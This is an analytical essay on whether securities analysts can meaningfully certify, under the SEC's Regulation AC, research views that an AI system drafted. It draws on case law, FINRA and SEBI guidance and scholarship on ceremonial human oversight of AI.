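# Can a human meaningfully certify views that an AI system drafted?

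## What securities analysts certify and why

In the United States, an analyst who publishes research on a company's shares or bonds through a brokerage firm must certify in the report that the views in it are the analyst's own. This duty comes from Regulation Analyst Certification (Regulation AC), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in February 2003. The signed certificate also covers the analyst's pay. For about two decades, readers could more or less assume that the signer had worked out the views, alone or with junior colleagues. AI systems now draft research reports, including the recommendations, and the signer may first see the argument when asked to approve it. Whether the certificate still makes anyone answerable for the opinion in such a report depends partly on what the SEC meant it to do after the Wall Street scandals of the early 2000s.

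### Research reports and who reads them

Most of these analysts are sell-side analysts, meaning they work for full-service broker-dealers. These firms sell securities to the public and often also run an investment bank, which helps companies issue shares and carry out mergers. The SEC's *Regulation Analyst Certification* (2002), the release that proposed the rule, notes that investors often see these analysts as experts on the companies they follow.

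The most visible part of a report is the rating, a recommendation that is often a single word, such as buy, sell or overweight (advice to hold more of a share than a benchmark index does). Many reports add a price target, the price the analyst expects the share to reach within a stated period. The analysis explaining both can be long, and it sometimes qualifies the rating a good deal.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body, regulates this format closely. Its rule on equity research, *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, requires a firm to define each of its ratings in every report, including the time horizon and any benchmark, and the definition has to fit the plain meaning of the word. A rating or price target needs a reasonable basis, a clear explanation of the valuation method and a fair account of the risks. A report with a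 rating must also state what percentage of its rated securities the firm rates buy, hold and sell, and what percentage of the companies in each group used it for investment banking in the past year. Once the firm has rated a share for a year, the report must include a price chart that marks each change of rating or target. A reader can therefore check whether the firm recommends nearly everything it covers, and how its earlier ratings and targets for the share turned out.

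Readers of analysts' research range from individual brokerage customers to professional asset managers. In his speech *Investment Research, Revisited*, SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda explained that managers may pay for brokers' research with their clients' money, within limits that Congress set. In *Regulation Analyst Certification* (2003), the release that adopted the rule, SEC staff estimated that US broker-dealers produced about 1.38 million reports a year and that there were about 5,200 analysts, or roughly one report per analyst per working day. The staff thought the report count was too high, but even so, certifying was always going to be routine.

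### From the dot-com boom to the rule

During the internet stock boom of the late 1990s, brokerage firms could use favorable research to attract investment banking clients, and an analyst's pay might depend heavily on how much of that business the firm won. In the summer of 1999, SEC staff began examining whether analysts reported to investment bankers, how firms paid them, and what financial interests they held in the companies they covered. The SEC was particularly concerned that many investors who relied on the recommendations might not know of these arrangements.

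The best-known evidence came from Merrill Lynch. In April 2002 Eliot Spitzer, then attorney general of New York, released internal emails in which the firm's analysts disparaged companies they were recommending to customers. Henry Blodget, Merrill's leading internet analyst, had called InfoSpace a "piece of junk" while the stock had Merrill's highest published rating. Merrill paid $100 million to settle with the states, according to Cydney Posner, writing for the law firm Cooley.

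In theory, disclosure can deal with a conflict of interest, because a reader who knows who pays the analyst can discount the advice. It helps much less when an analyst writes the opposite of what he thinks. When the SEC adopted Regulation AC, it cited news reports that some analysts had published views they did not hold and had told institutional investors something materially different. It also cited its January 2003 settlement of a fraud case with the broker-dealer Robertson Stephens, in which an analyst's recommendations on a company were inconsistent with what the analyst said about it privately. In such cases, customers who saw only the published report were worse off than those who could call the analyst.

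Regulation AC was one of several overlapping reforms. In May 2002 the SEC approved rules that barred firms from tying analysts' pay to particular banking deals and from offering favorable research to win business. The rules came from the New York Stock Exchange and the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor. The SEC voted to propose Regulation AC on July 24. Six days later President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on corporate fraud and accounting that also ordered further rules on analysts' conflicts of interest. Regulation AC took effect on April 14, 2003.

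Two weeks after that, the SEC (2003) and other regulators announced enforcement actions against ten leading firms, known as the Global Research Analyst Settlement. In its *Statement Regarding Global Settlement Related to Analyst Conflicts of Interest* (2003), the SEC charged that the firms had failed to keep their research independent of investment banking interests. The ten agreed to pay $875 million in penalties and disgorgement (the surrender of improper gains). Posner includes Merrill's earlier $100 million in that sum. Deutsche Bank and Thomas Weisel Partners followed in 2004, bringing the total to twelve firms.

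The firms also accepted undertakings, which were continuing restrictions that separated their analysts from their investment bankers. These were meant to remove the pressure on analysts, while Regulation AC made analysts vouch for their reports whatever pressure they had faced.

### What Regulation AC requires

The certificate must come from the "research analyst", whom the SEC defined as "any natural person who is primarily responsible for the preparation of the content" of such a report. A natural person is a human being, not a company, so the firm cannot normally sign in the analyst's place. The SEC made an exception for reports that come from a quantitative model and have no identified analyst. The definition applies whatever the person's job title. If several people share primary responsibility, all of them must certify. Junior analysts who help with the report don't have to certify,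 but the anti-fraud laws still apply to them. A firm cannot avoid the duty by taking every name off the report.

The responsible analyst first attests that all of the views in the report accurately reflect his or her personal views about the securities and companies it covers. This statement applies to both the rating and the analysis. According to the SEC, the certificate may be false if the analysis contradicts the rating, because nobody can sincerely hold both views.

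The analyst then makes one of two statements about pay. Usually, the analyst states that no pay, past, present or future, is directly or indirectly linked to the particular recommendations or views in the report. An analyst who cannot say this must disclose the link, give the source, amount and purpose of the money, and warn that it could influence the recommendation. Payments from outside the firm count too, including those from the company under review. Bonuses for recommendations that turn out well do not count, because the SEC was concerned about analysts being paid to express a particular view and did not object to rewarding good recommendations. Both statements must be clear and prominent, either on the front page or where the front page directs the reader.

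A firm breaks the rule if it distributes a report without the analyst's certificate, so it cannot lawfully distribute a report that the analyst refuses to sign. In 2002 the SEC asked whether analysts should be able to certify instead that a report did not reflect their views, but the final rule does not include that option.

Public appearances, which include interviews, seminars and online forums, are subject to looser rules. Within thirty days after any quarter in which an analyst appears in public, the firm must record a statement from the analyst that the views expressed matched the analyst's personal views at the time, and that no pay depended on them. If the analyst does not provide the statement, the firm must promptly notify its examining authority in writing. For the next 120 days, it must also disclose in every report by that analyst that the statement was not provided. The staff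 expected "few, if any" such notices, because analysts and firms would have strong reasons to avoid them.

Commenters asked what would happen when a supervisor or review committee changed the analyst's text. The SEC answered that the certification requirement does not prevent such review. If the analyst believes the final report still reflects his or her personal views, the analyst may sign. Otherwise, the firm cannot use the report. Under this reasoning, the test applies to the finished document at the time of signing, regardless of who wrote each sentence.

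The SEC wrote in 2002 that the rule concerns whether analysts believe their recommendations, not whether the recommendations are accurate. It also said that the rule gives investors no new grounds to sue. Analysts could already break the anti-fraud laws by making recommendations that they didn't believe or that had no basis, and the certificate makes explicit a promise that the SEC considered implicit in any published opinion. The wording of the certificate covers only belief, so an analyst who signs it attests to holding the stated view at that time, but not to having adequate grounds for it.

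The SEC nevertheless hoped the rule would improve research, arguing that personal certification would give analysts an incentive to examine the basis for their recommendations more closely. It offered no data to support this. Ten commenters supported the rule, but three doubted that it would do much for investor protection or confidence. One of the three was the North American Securities Administrators Association, which represents state regulators and was a party to the global settlement.

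In their cost estimates, SEC staff allowed one minute per report for adding the certificate and disclosures, or about 22,930 hours a year across all broker-dealers. That minute covers the paperwork but not the work of forming an opinion, which the SEC could take for granted because somebody had to write the report. The SEC also expected firms to hold records documenting the process behind each certificate, but it did not say what those records should contain.

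### The supervisor's approval

A research report for the general public needs a second sign-off, by a named person. With some exceptions, FINRA's Rule 2210 requires a suitably qualified principal (a registered manager of the firm) to approve each retail communication before use. A retail communication is one that reaches more than 25 retail customers within thirty days. Firms may adopt other review procedures for material that goes only to institutional investors.

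FINRA's *1220. Registration Categories* lets only two kinds of registered person approve equity research reports. A Research Principal may approve reports and also supervise analysts, and must qualify as a research analyst or a supervisory analyst and pass the general examination for principals. A Supervisory Analyst only approves content, works under a Research Principal, and must pass a dedicated examination. FINRA waives the securities analysis part of that examination for candidates who have passed the first level of the Chartered Financial Analyst program. Investment bankers may not review or approve a report before publication.

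The supervisor checks that the report meets the firm's standards but does not have to agree with it. Communications must be fair and balanced, and must not mislead or contain exaggerated or unwarranted claims. Under Rule 2241, the firm also needs policies designed to ensure that research reflects its analysts' "truly held opinions" and that each rating has a reasonable basis. The supervisor can check whether a rating has a reasonable basis by reading the draft and asking for the evidence. It is much harder to tell from the document whether the analyst truly holds the opinion, so the supervisor largely has to rely on the certificate for that.

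In *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), published in July, FINRA staff proposed to end the blanket requirement for a second signature on retail communications. Firms would instead decide, according to risk, which ones a principal must approve in advance. The staff proposed this partly because the speed and volume of AI-generated communications make prior approval difficult. Commenters had also told FINRA that the requirement fits badly with extensive use of AI in the review itself. Firms would remain responsible for what they publish, whether a person or an AI system generated it.

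Retail research reports are the notable exception. A principal or supervisory analyst would still have to review each one before first use, although the rule would now impose this duty by requiring firms to adopt procedures for it. Connors, Leon and colleagues (2026) highlight this exception in *FINRA Seeks to Modernize Rule 2210*, their summary for the law firm Holland & Knight. FINRA gave no detailed reason for it. Research would therefore keep a compulsory human check that FINRA considers impractical for much other AI-generated material. The proposal is not yet a rule. In its October 2026 agenda, FINRA planned to file it with the SEC in the second quarter of 2027.

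### The end of the global settlement

At the largest firms, the settlement's undertakings used to apply alongside the certificate and the supervisor's approval. On December 5, 2025, the SEC (2025) consented to end the undertakings that remained. The original judgments had included a sunset clause for terms that later rules superseded, and the firms argued that Rule 2241, in force since 2015, had superseded these. Mark Uyeda (2025), in *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement*, welcomed the step and blamed outdated requirements for part of the decline in research on smaller companies. The change needed approval from the federal district court for the Southern District of New York, which Robert Cook, in *Time to Move On*, a post from early January 2026, reported the court had given.

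Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC from 1993 to 2001, objected in a *Wall Street Journal* article on December 21, 2025, titled "The SEC May Make Wall Street Analysts Corrupt Again". According to Cook, FINRA's chief executive, Levitt's main concern was the loss of chaperoning, the requirement that a third person attend every communication between research and investment banking. In 2003, Levitt had told the makers of Frontline's *The Wall Street Fix* that the $1.4 billion settlement meant little without a complete separation of the two businesses.

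Two SEC officials, Jamie Selway of the Division of Trading and Markets and Keith Cassidy of the Division of Examinations, answered Levitt in a joint statement. Steven Lofchie, in *SEC Directors Defend Expiration of Global Research Analyst Settlement*, quotes them as calling the settlement a stopgap. They described Regulation AC, Rule 2241 and its counterpart for debt research, Rule 2242, as protections "broader in scope" and "more enforceable in practice". Cook added that FINRA's rules reach more than 250 firms that the settlement never covered. In response to one of Levitt's examples, he said that an analyst at a firm outside the settlement had improperly solicited business before a planned share offering in 2014, but so had analysts at several firms inside it, and FINRA punished them all under its own rules.

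That example shows that the undertakings could fail, but not how often a chaperone kept a banker from pressuring an analyst, since there is no record of conversations that were prevented. Older evidence supports Levitt. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2012 that the industry rules of the time were less stringent than the settlement in some areas. Those rules preceded Rule 2241, however, and the law firm Simpson Thacher's *SEC Agrees to Terminate Remaining Undertakings Under the Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) predicts that the practical impact of ending the undertakings may be limited. Rule 2242 is a weaker replacement in one respect. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *WilmerHale Discusses a Bold New Regulatory Landscape for Research* (2015) explains that many of the rule's requirements do not apply to debt research that goes only to qualifying institutional investors.

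Regulation AC is an odd item in the officials' list because Uyeda counts it among developments since 2004, but it was already in force when the regulators announced the settlement in April 2003. It gave investors nothing new in 2025. One of the safeguards beside it is now gone, and officials cite the analyst's personal certificate as a reason investors do not need that safeguard back.

The remaining rules may loosen too. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, asked for changes to Rule 2241 in *Form Meets Function* (2025), and Lofchie would cut back the research rules much further. FINRA held a roundtable on research in January 2026 and lists streamlining these rules among its priorities. As of October 2026, however, FINRA had not amended Rule 2241 since 2019, and its agenda listed no pending or recently approved change to that rule or to Rule 2242.

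### Signing a view one has not formed

Merrill's customers did not know what Blodget really thought of InfoSpace. An analyst in that position who certifies the published view as his own is lying, and an email can prove it. The SEC wrote Regulation AC for this situation. It assumed that the analyst had a view and worried that the published one might differ.

An AI draft is text, figures or a recommendation that an AI system produces and a person then approves. Suppose a system reads a company's filings, builds a forecast, proposes a buy rating with a price target and writes twelve pages in support. The responsible analyst reads them, finds nothing wrong and signs. The analyst has no hidden opinion, so no email will turn up in which the analyst calls the company junk. But the certificate is the same whether the analyst weighed the argument and came to agree with it or has no opinion of the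 company beyond a sense that the draft looks fine.

The rule's wording does not make clear who is "primarily responsible" for preparing content that a machine wrote, or whether a view the signer acquired by reading the report counts as personal. The SEC's answer about supervisors' edits suggests that it is enough for the signer to believe the view when signing, whoever or whatever wrote the words. But that answer concerned analysts who had formed their own position before anyone else edited the text, and who could tell when an edit departed from it. If an AI system writes the draft first, the signer may have no prior position to compare it with. It is unclear whether such a signer can certify the view in any sense that makes them accountable for it.

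## The view that a signature makes the opinion the signer's own

One answer is that the origin of the words makes no difference. Chief executives put their names to letters that assistants wrote, and nobody lets them off when a letter turns out to be false. On this view, an analyst who reads an AI draft, comes to agree with it and signs has adopted the opinion, and the certificate is as good as any other. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

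1. People have always signed documents that others drafted, and their signatures still bind them.
2. The law attributes a statement to whoever has final authority over it, whoever wrote the words.
3. An analyst has final authority over an AI draft, because the analyst can change it or refuse to sign.
4. An analyst who signs an AI draft therefore answers for the opinion in it, just as if the analyst had written it.

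Regulators usually state the conclusion without the argument, but US securities law offers some support for each premise.

### Signing what other people drafted

Since long before AI, junior analysts have built forecasts and written much of the text of research reports that a senior analyst signs. The SEC deliberately left juniors out of the duty to certify. When commenters objected that its definition of a research analyst was broader than the industry's, it replied that the duty to certify was narrower in this respect. The industry's rules covered juniors to stop abuses such as trading ahead of a report, which anyone on the team could commit. For Regulation AC, the SEC thought a certificate from the people primarily responsible for the views was enough.

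The SEC also likened the certificate to the certifications that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires from corporate officers about their companies' financial statements. The chief executive certifies statements that finance staff prepared.

The SEC's guidance on supervisors' revisions is a closer precedent for AI drafts, since a supervisor may want to change the view itself and not just the wording. The Securities Industry Association, then the brokers' trade body, had argued that a review committee should be able to hold analysts to a written policy on when to raise, lower or withhold a rating. The SEC allowed such review as long as the analyst still believed the final report, so an analyst could certify a downgrade that a committee first suggested. People often form opinions this way. An analyst's view of a company may begin with a remark from a competitor's finance director or an argument in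 a rival's report, but it is the analyst's own once the analyst is convinced. A defender of AI drafting would treat persuasion by software the same way.

However, Regulation AC requires the signer to be primarily responsible for preparing the report's content. If a brokerage firm distributes research from an outside company that is not sufficiently independent of it, the firm must make sure that the report includes the outside analyst's certificate. Nothing in the rule lets one of the firm's own employees read the report, agree with it and sign instead, so authorship, or something close to it, seems to matter.

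The defender can answer that someone can be responsible for preparing a report without writing it, just as a newspaper editor is responsible for preparing the paper but writes few of the articles. The SEC's wording also varied, referring in some places to responsibility for preparing the content and in others to responsibility for "the views expressed in the report". An analyst who gave the AI system its task, checked the result and decided on the rating could plausibly claim both kinds of responsibility, but one who received a finished draft from someone else's system has a much weaker claim to being responsible for preparing it.

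### Final authority over a statement

The leading case on who makes a statement is *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders*, which the US Supreme Court decided 5–4 in June 2011. Janus Capital Management, an investment adviser, had helped prepare prospectuses for a group of mutual funds. Investors sued it under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, over alleged misstatements in the prospectuses. The rule forbids anyone to "make" an untrue statement of a material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities.

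Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, held that the maker of a statement is the person or entity with "ultimate authority" over it. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Limits the Meaning of "Making" a Statement Under Rule 10b-5* (2011) explains that this includes authority over the content and over whether and how to release it. Someone who only prepares a statement on another's behalf is not its maker, so the adviser had not made the statements in the funds' prospectuses. In a passage quoted in Day Pitney's *Supreme Court Limits Primary Liability Under Rule 10(b)(5)* (2011), Thomas compared the maker to a speaker who delivers a speechwriter's words. The speechwriter may draft the whole speech, but the speaker controls its content and takes the credit or the blame.

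According to Cooley's *Supreme Court Limits 10b5 Liability to Companies and Company Officials Making Statements*, the Court added that when a document attributes a statement to a party, this is "strong evidence" that that party, and nobody else, made it. An analyst's certificate fits that description because it names the analyst and is usually in the first person. If a speech belongs to the speaker even when a speechwriter wrote all of it, it is hard to see why a report should belong less to its signer because software wrote it.

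A signature does not always make the signer the maker of a statement, though. Francis Lorenzo, who worked in the securities industry, sent emails containing false statements that he had copied and pasted from text his boss supplied. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Holds That Persons Who Do Not Make Misstatements Can Nevertheless* recounts how a federal appeals court decided that the boss was the maker because he had kept ultimate authority, even though the emails carried Lorenzo's name and phone number. The judges observed that people often put such a signature line on messages they send for somebody else. In 2019 Justice Stephen Breyer, who had dissented in *Janus*, wrote for six justices that Lorenzo was still liable for taking part in a scheme to defraud by distributing the statements, as SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* (2019) reports. But an analyst who honestly overlooks a machine's mistake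 has not joined a scheme to defraud, so *Lorenzo* offers limited help in holding careless signers to account.

The case bears more directly on the premise that the signer can refuse. If a research director expects analysts to pass on whatever the firm's AI system recommends, the director or the firm has the final say over the report, and the analyst's position looks much like Lorenzo's. Regulation AC gives the analyst some protection, because the firm cannot lawfully distribute the report without the certificate. The certificate is also a separate statement from the report. A firm may well have ultimate authority over a report it edits, approves and publishes, but only the analyst can certify their personal views.

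*Janus* therefore gives good grounds for treating the analyst as the maker of the certificate, but it does not help to decide whether the certificate is true. The dispute was over which party had made the statements in a prospectus, so the Court did not have to consider whether anyone at the funds believed them. Someone can be fully answerable for a speech without believing it, but an analyst who certifies views without holding them has signed a false certificate.

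### How regulators treat AI-generated text

FINRA's position most closely resembles the argument where it concerns firms. In a May 2024 FAQ answer about its communications rule, FINRA wrote that firms are responsible for their communications whether a human or an AI system generates them. The following month it sent its members Regulatory Notice 24-09, *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), which describes FINRA's rules as "technology neutral". They apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool, whether a firm builds the system itself or uses an outside supplier's. FINRA stressed that the notice created no new requirements or new interpretations of existing ones.

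FINRA repeated the position in its annual oversight report of December 2025, according to a summary by the law firm Debevoise, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Another law firm, Baker Donelson, warned brokers in *FINRA's GenAI Playbook* that "The AI did it" will not be a defense, in the firm's words rather than FINRA's. The position now affects many more firms than it did in 2024. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reported on December 7 that a quarter of FINRA's members had told the regulator they used generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

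Under an older FINRA doctrine, a firm is responsible for a third party's content if the firm has "adopted" that content or become "entangled" with it. According to FINRA, a firm that lets its representatives send investors to an outside company's presentation about securities has adopted the presentation, and a firm that paid for the presentation or helped arrange it is entangled with it. It doesn't matter whether anyone at the firm agrees with the presenter. A firm can adopt an AI draft in this sense just by publishing it.

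Regulation AC requires more than that, since an analyst must hold the views in the report. FINRA did not mention Regulation AC in the 2024 notice. The notice's examples of promising uses included summarizing a firm's research reports and finding information in companies' filings, but not writing the research. FINRA invited firms to seek guidance where using AI makes one of its own rules ambiguous. A firm could ask, for instance, whether an opinion that an analyst first read in an AI draft can be "truly held", as Rule 2241 requires.

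The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) makes research analysts who use AI tools solely responsible for the security of clients' data and for research based on the tools' output. Under guidelines of January 8, 2025, analysts must also tell clients how far they use AI, as Fox Mandal's *RAs and IAs to take on additional responsibilities* explains. A month later, SEBI extended the principle to everyone it regulates. Regulation 16C, added by the *Securities and Exchange Board of India (Intermediaries) (Amendment) Regulations, 2025* (2025), makes users of AI "solely responsible" whatever the scale of their use and whether they designed the tool or bought it. This covers investors' data, any output they rely on and compliance with the law, according to SCC Online (2025).

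SEBI reorganized its guidance in 2026 but does not seem to have abandoned the principle. On February 6 it replaced its earlier circulars for research analysts with a single Master Circular, which preserved obligations that had arisen under them (TaxGuru, 2026). Regulation 16C is not a circular, and an August overview of India's AI rules in the professional journal Chartered Secretary (2026) still includes it. That month, Bulusu (2026) reported in *SEBI plans guidelines for responsible AI use in trading* that SEBI's chair, Tuhin Pandey, had promised AI guidelines soon, with an emphasis on clear accountability.

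The word "solely" makes it hard for an analyst to blame the company that sold the software. But SEBI's *Securities and Exchange Board of India (Research Analysts) Regulations, 2014* (2014) also provide for "non-individual" research analysts, such as companies, so the sole responsibility may fall on a business and not on the employee who approved the report. Like FINRA, SEBI holds whoever uses an AI system responsible for what it produces. That responsibility is a large part of what the argument is meant to establish, but it doesn't settle whether the opinion has become the signer's own.

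### Why a junior analyst is different

Junior analysts contribute more than text, so the comparison with them is incomplete. A senior analyst who doubts a forecast can ask the junior where it came from, and the junior knows whether it rests on a call to a supplier, last year's figure or a guess. An AI system will also answer, often fluently, but it may be composing a justification on request rather than reporting how it arrived at the number. In the oversight report that Almazora describes, FINRA listed "limited auditability" among the problems with AI agents, which carry out multistep tasks with little human involvement.

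A junior also has a reputation to protect and may lose the job for inventing a figure. A senior who has worked with the same junior for three years knows which parts of the work to check. A firm can build up a record of an AI system's errors too, but the system has no career at stake, and its supplier may replace it with a new version that makes different mistakes.

Juniors also face legal consequences under the anti-fraud laws, even though they do not certify. So when a senior signed a junior's draft, the junior already had reason to get it right. The certificate did not mention the junior, but its reliability depended partly on the junior's work and on what the junior stood to lose.

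The speechwriter comparison fails for a different reason. A politician normally decides what to argue for and the speechwriter finds the words, but an AI system that proposes a buy rating supplies the position too. This makes no difference under *Janus*, where the test is control, but it could matter a great deal under Regulation AC, which requires the signer to believe the position.

Defenders of the signature can accept that an AI system cannot bear any responsibility and answer that the signer therefore bears all of it. In one respect, this is better than sharing responsibility within a team. If a team produces a bad report, the senior can claim to have relied on the junior, the junior can point out that the senior approved it, and both may be partly right. A signer who relied on an AI system has no colleague to share the blame, and one who understands this has a stronger reason to check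 the draft.

The answer works as an account of whom to blame. It is less convincing as an account of why a reader should trust the report, because a signer can be liable for a number without knowing where it came from. When an AI writes the draft instead of a junior, the signer has to make up for the loss of the junior's knowledge of it.

### What the signer has to do

To make up for it, the signer must do some of the work that a trusted junior would have done. The signer must at least trace the figures that drive the rating back to the company's filings and test the assumptions behind the price target. The signer also needs to know the company well enough to notice what the draft leaves out, since omissions are hard to find by rereading it. An analyst who has followed the company for years may be able to do this quickly, but someone who has just taken over the coverage may not be able to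 do it at all.

The signer also needs enough time and a real chance to refuse. If AI drafting raised an analyst's output from about one report a day, the rate in 2003, to five, an analyst who did nothing else in an eight-hour day would have about an hour and a half for each. Analysts could seldom refuse to sign if their firm set such a quota or held refusals against them. Even with enough time, people may not review AI drafts well, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

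Finally, the signer has to reach a view. The amount of thought legally required depends on how courts treat sincere but poorly grounded opinions, though adopting an opinion must involve more than finding nothing wrong with it. An analyst who has adopted a buy rating should be able to explain to a client, without consulting the draft, why the share is a buy and not a hold, and what news would change that. If the system had instead produced twelve equally fluent pages supporting a sell rating for the same company, and the analyst would have signed them just as readily, then the analyst has not adopted either opinion.

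## The view that signing an AI draft is a formality

An analyst with several AI drafts to approve in a day may not trace the figures, test the assumptions and reach a view on each one. Critics of human sign-off expect this to be the usual case. They think a signature on an AI draft then gives the public someone to blame without giving anyone control over its content. Their case rests on three claims:

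- Reviewers cannot check fluent text as fast as a machine produces it.
- A signature lets an organization adopt a tool that it could not otherwise justify.
- When the tool fails, the blame falls on the person with the least power over it.

Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a firm could give its analysts all the time they need and still blame them for faults in software they didn't choose. The critics drew their evidence mainly from government agencies, aircraft and nuclear plants, and not all of it applies equally well to securities research.

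### Checking drafts as fast as they arrive

*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) covers 122 studies on accountability for language models. It distinguishes ceremonial review, in which a person formally signs off the output, from substantive review, in which the person questions the evidence and reasoning behind it. Substantive review requires access to the sources and clear criteria for rejecting the output. Researchers in this literature repeatedly warn that review becomes ceremonial when reviewers are overloaded or the text is fluent enough. One example in the paper is a credit officer checking an AI-written credit memo, a job much like the analyst's. However, the paper found that researchers had evaluated human oversight mostly under simulated conditions, so it is unclear how often review becomes ceremonial in real workplaces.

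Reviewers use the quality of the writing as a clue to where the problems are. When a junior analyst has not understood a company's loan terms, the paragraph about them is often vague, and the senior analyst knows what to question. A language model can describe invented loan terms as clearly as real ones. *HAIF* (2026), a proposed framework for teams of people and AI systems, argues that polished AI output therefore gets less scrutiny when it needs more. It adds that organizations adopt AI to save the time of their most skilled people, but need those same people to check the results. It gives no measurements for either point. Checking a forecast may well take less time than building one, so the firm may still save time, though less than the speed of drafting suggests.

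*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once material persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle. It cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at two computer science conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented, which peer reviewers had missed. But the argument assumes that anyone can submit material and that reviewers can't control how much arrives. A brokerage firm decides how many reports to draft, so if its analysts are overloaded, the firm has chosen to overload them and could publish less.

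Ben Green of the University of Michigan's Ford School makes the broadest version of the claim. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that they assume, without examining it, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He concluded from the existing evidence that people cannot do so reliably, but he accepts that nobody knows how much they would improve with better training or design. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) summarizes his later comments to the *Financial Times*, which concerned working conditions as well as ability. He said that overseers of automated account bans "are on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

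This leaves a strong and a weak version of the claim. The strong version is that no reviewer could check an AI draft properly. That goes further than Green's evidence, and experiments on missed errors are directly relevant to it. The weak version, that firms will not give reviewers enough time, is easier to believe because a firm that pays for a full check of every draft loses some of the savings it hoped for.

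### A signature in place of a justification

Green's second objection is that human oversight creates a loophole. An agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who approves each output, which reassures people who would otherwise ask whether the algorithm works. Green would require the agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using it and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification and the evidence. The loophole matters more as human review becomes more common. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as fast becoming the default safeguard in US public-sector AI policy.

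In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) name the practice after greenwashing, the use of environmental language to make a product look better than it is. An organization humanwashes when it advertises a "human in the loop" without showing that the human has any effect. They argue that the law can encourage this, because some rights under European data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, which gives an organization a reason to put a person somewhere in the process. The paper is conceptual and has no new data on how common humanwashing is. To find out, they propose surveying and observing the people supposedly in the loop and tracking how often they override the system.

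In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) explain why a person who must approve every output may still have no effect. They distinguish a gate from a switch. A person is a gate if the process cannot produce a result without that person's contribution, and a switch if the process runs by default but the person can stop or change it. Someone whose approval is required is a gate, however routine the approval becomes, while someone who can veto a result within a time limit is a switch. Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the process and able to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. Someone who clicks "approve" every time without exercising judgment is therefore a gate but not an overseer.

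Under Regulation AC, a firm cannot lawfully distribute a research report without the analyst's certificate, so the analyst can block it. A principal must also approve retail research and can block it too. Both have passed examinations in their own work, but knowing how to value a company is different from knowing how a particular AI system tends to go wrong. A third signature would not help if that signer also lacked this knowledge.

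Baum and Laux also ask whether the person could have reached the same judgment by independent means. Suppose an analyst relies on one AI system to summarize a company's filings, track its competitors and draft the report. If the system is wrong about how the company earns its money, the draft will match everything the analyst has read. The analyst may sincerely believe the recommendation after long thought and still be poorly placed to catch the error. Baum and Laux suggest putting an independent overseer at another level of the organization when one person both takes part in a process and oversees it.

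The claim about justification fits securities research only in part. FINRA's rules are technology neutral, so a firm does not need a human signature to justify using AI. It does need one to publish the resulting research, unless the report qualifies for the exception for quantitative models. The certificate is also worded the same way whether or not the analyst did the analysis. The objection applies only to a firm that lacks good evidence that its system produces sound research and offers the analyst's approval as a substitute.

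### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the best-known term in this debate, "moral crumple zone", for a human operator who has limited control over a system but takes the blame when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation.

One of her main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Yet the plant's managers had known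 for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident, and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

Elish finds a similar pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated systems, had to fly the aircraft themselves. American news coverage focused on their mistakes. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and the "final authority" over its operation. This rule resembles the *Janus* test, under which the maker of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over it. Elish objects that automation has distributed control among many people while responsibility has stayed with the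 pilot.

Elish shows that early public accounts of these accidents blamed the operators more than their control warranted. A few famous accidents can't show how often this happens, and she says her subject is the public perception of blame, not legal liability. In her counterexample, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s, and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Patients' reports of pain were the technicians' only sign that the machine had malfunctioned.

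Later writers apply the idea to current AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends drugs the patient should not take, and people then blame the nurse for missing the error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a loan-servicing system whose human reviewer went through 300 proposals a day and approved freezing customers' accounts. That allows 96 seconds per proposal in an eight-hour day. It treats such a reviewer as a moral crumple zone, but adds that the organization remains accountable under European data protection law. The reviewer's approvals are then evidence that the organization designed its oversight badly.

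FINRA holds US brokerage firms responsible for what they publish, so they cannot pass all the legal blame to the analyst. But the certificate is the analyst's own statement, and a firm could dismiss the analyst who signed a bad report and keep using the software.

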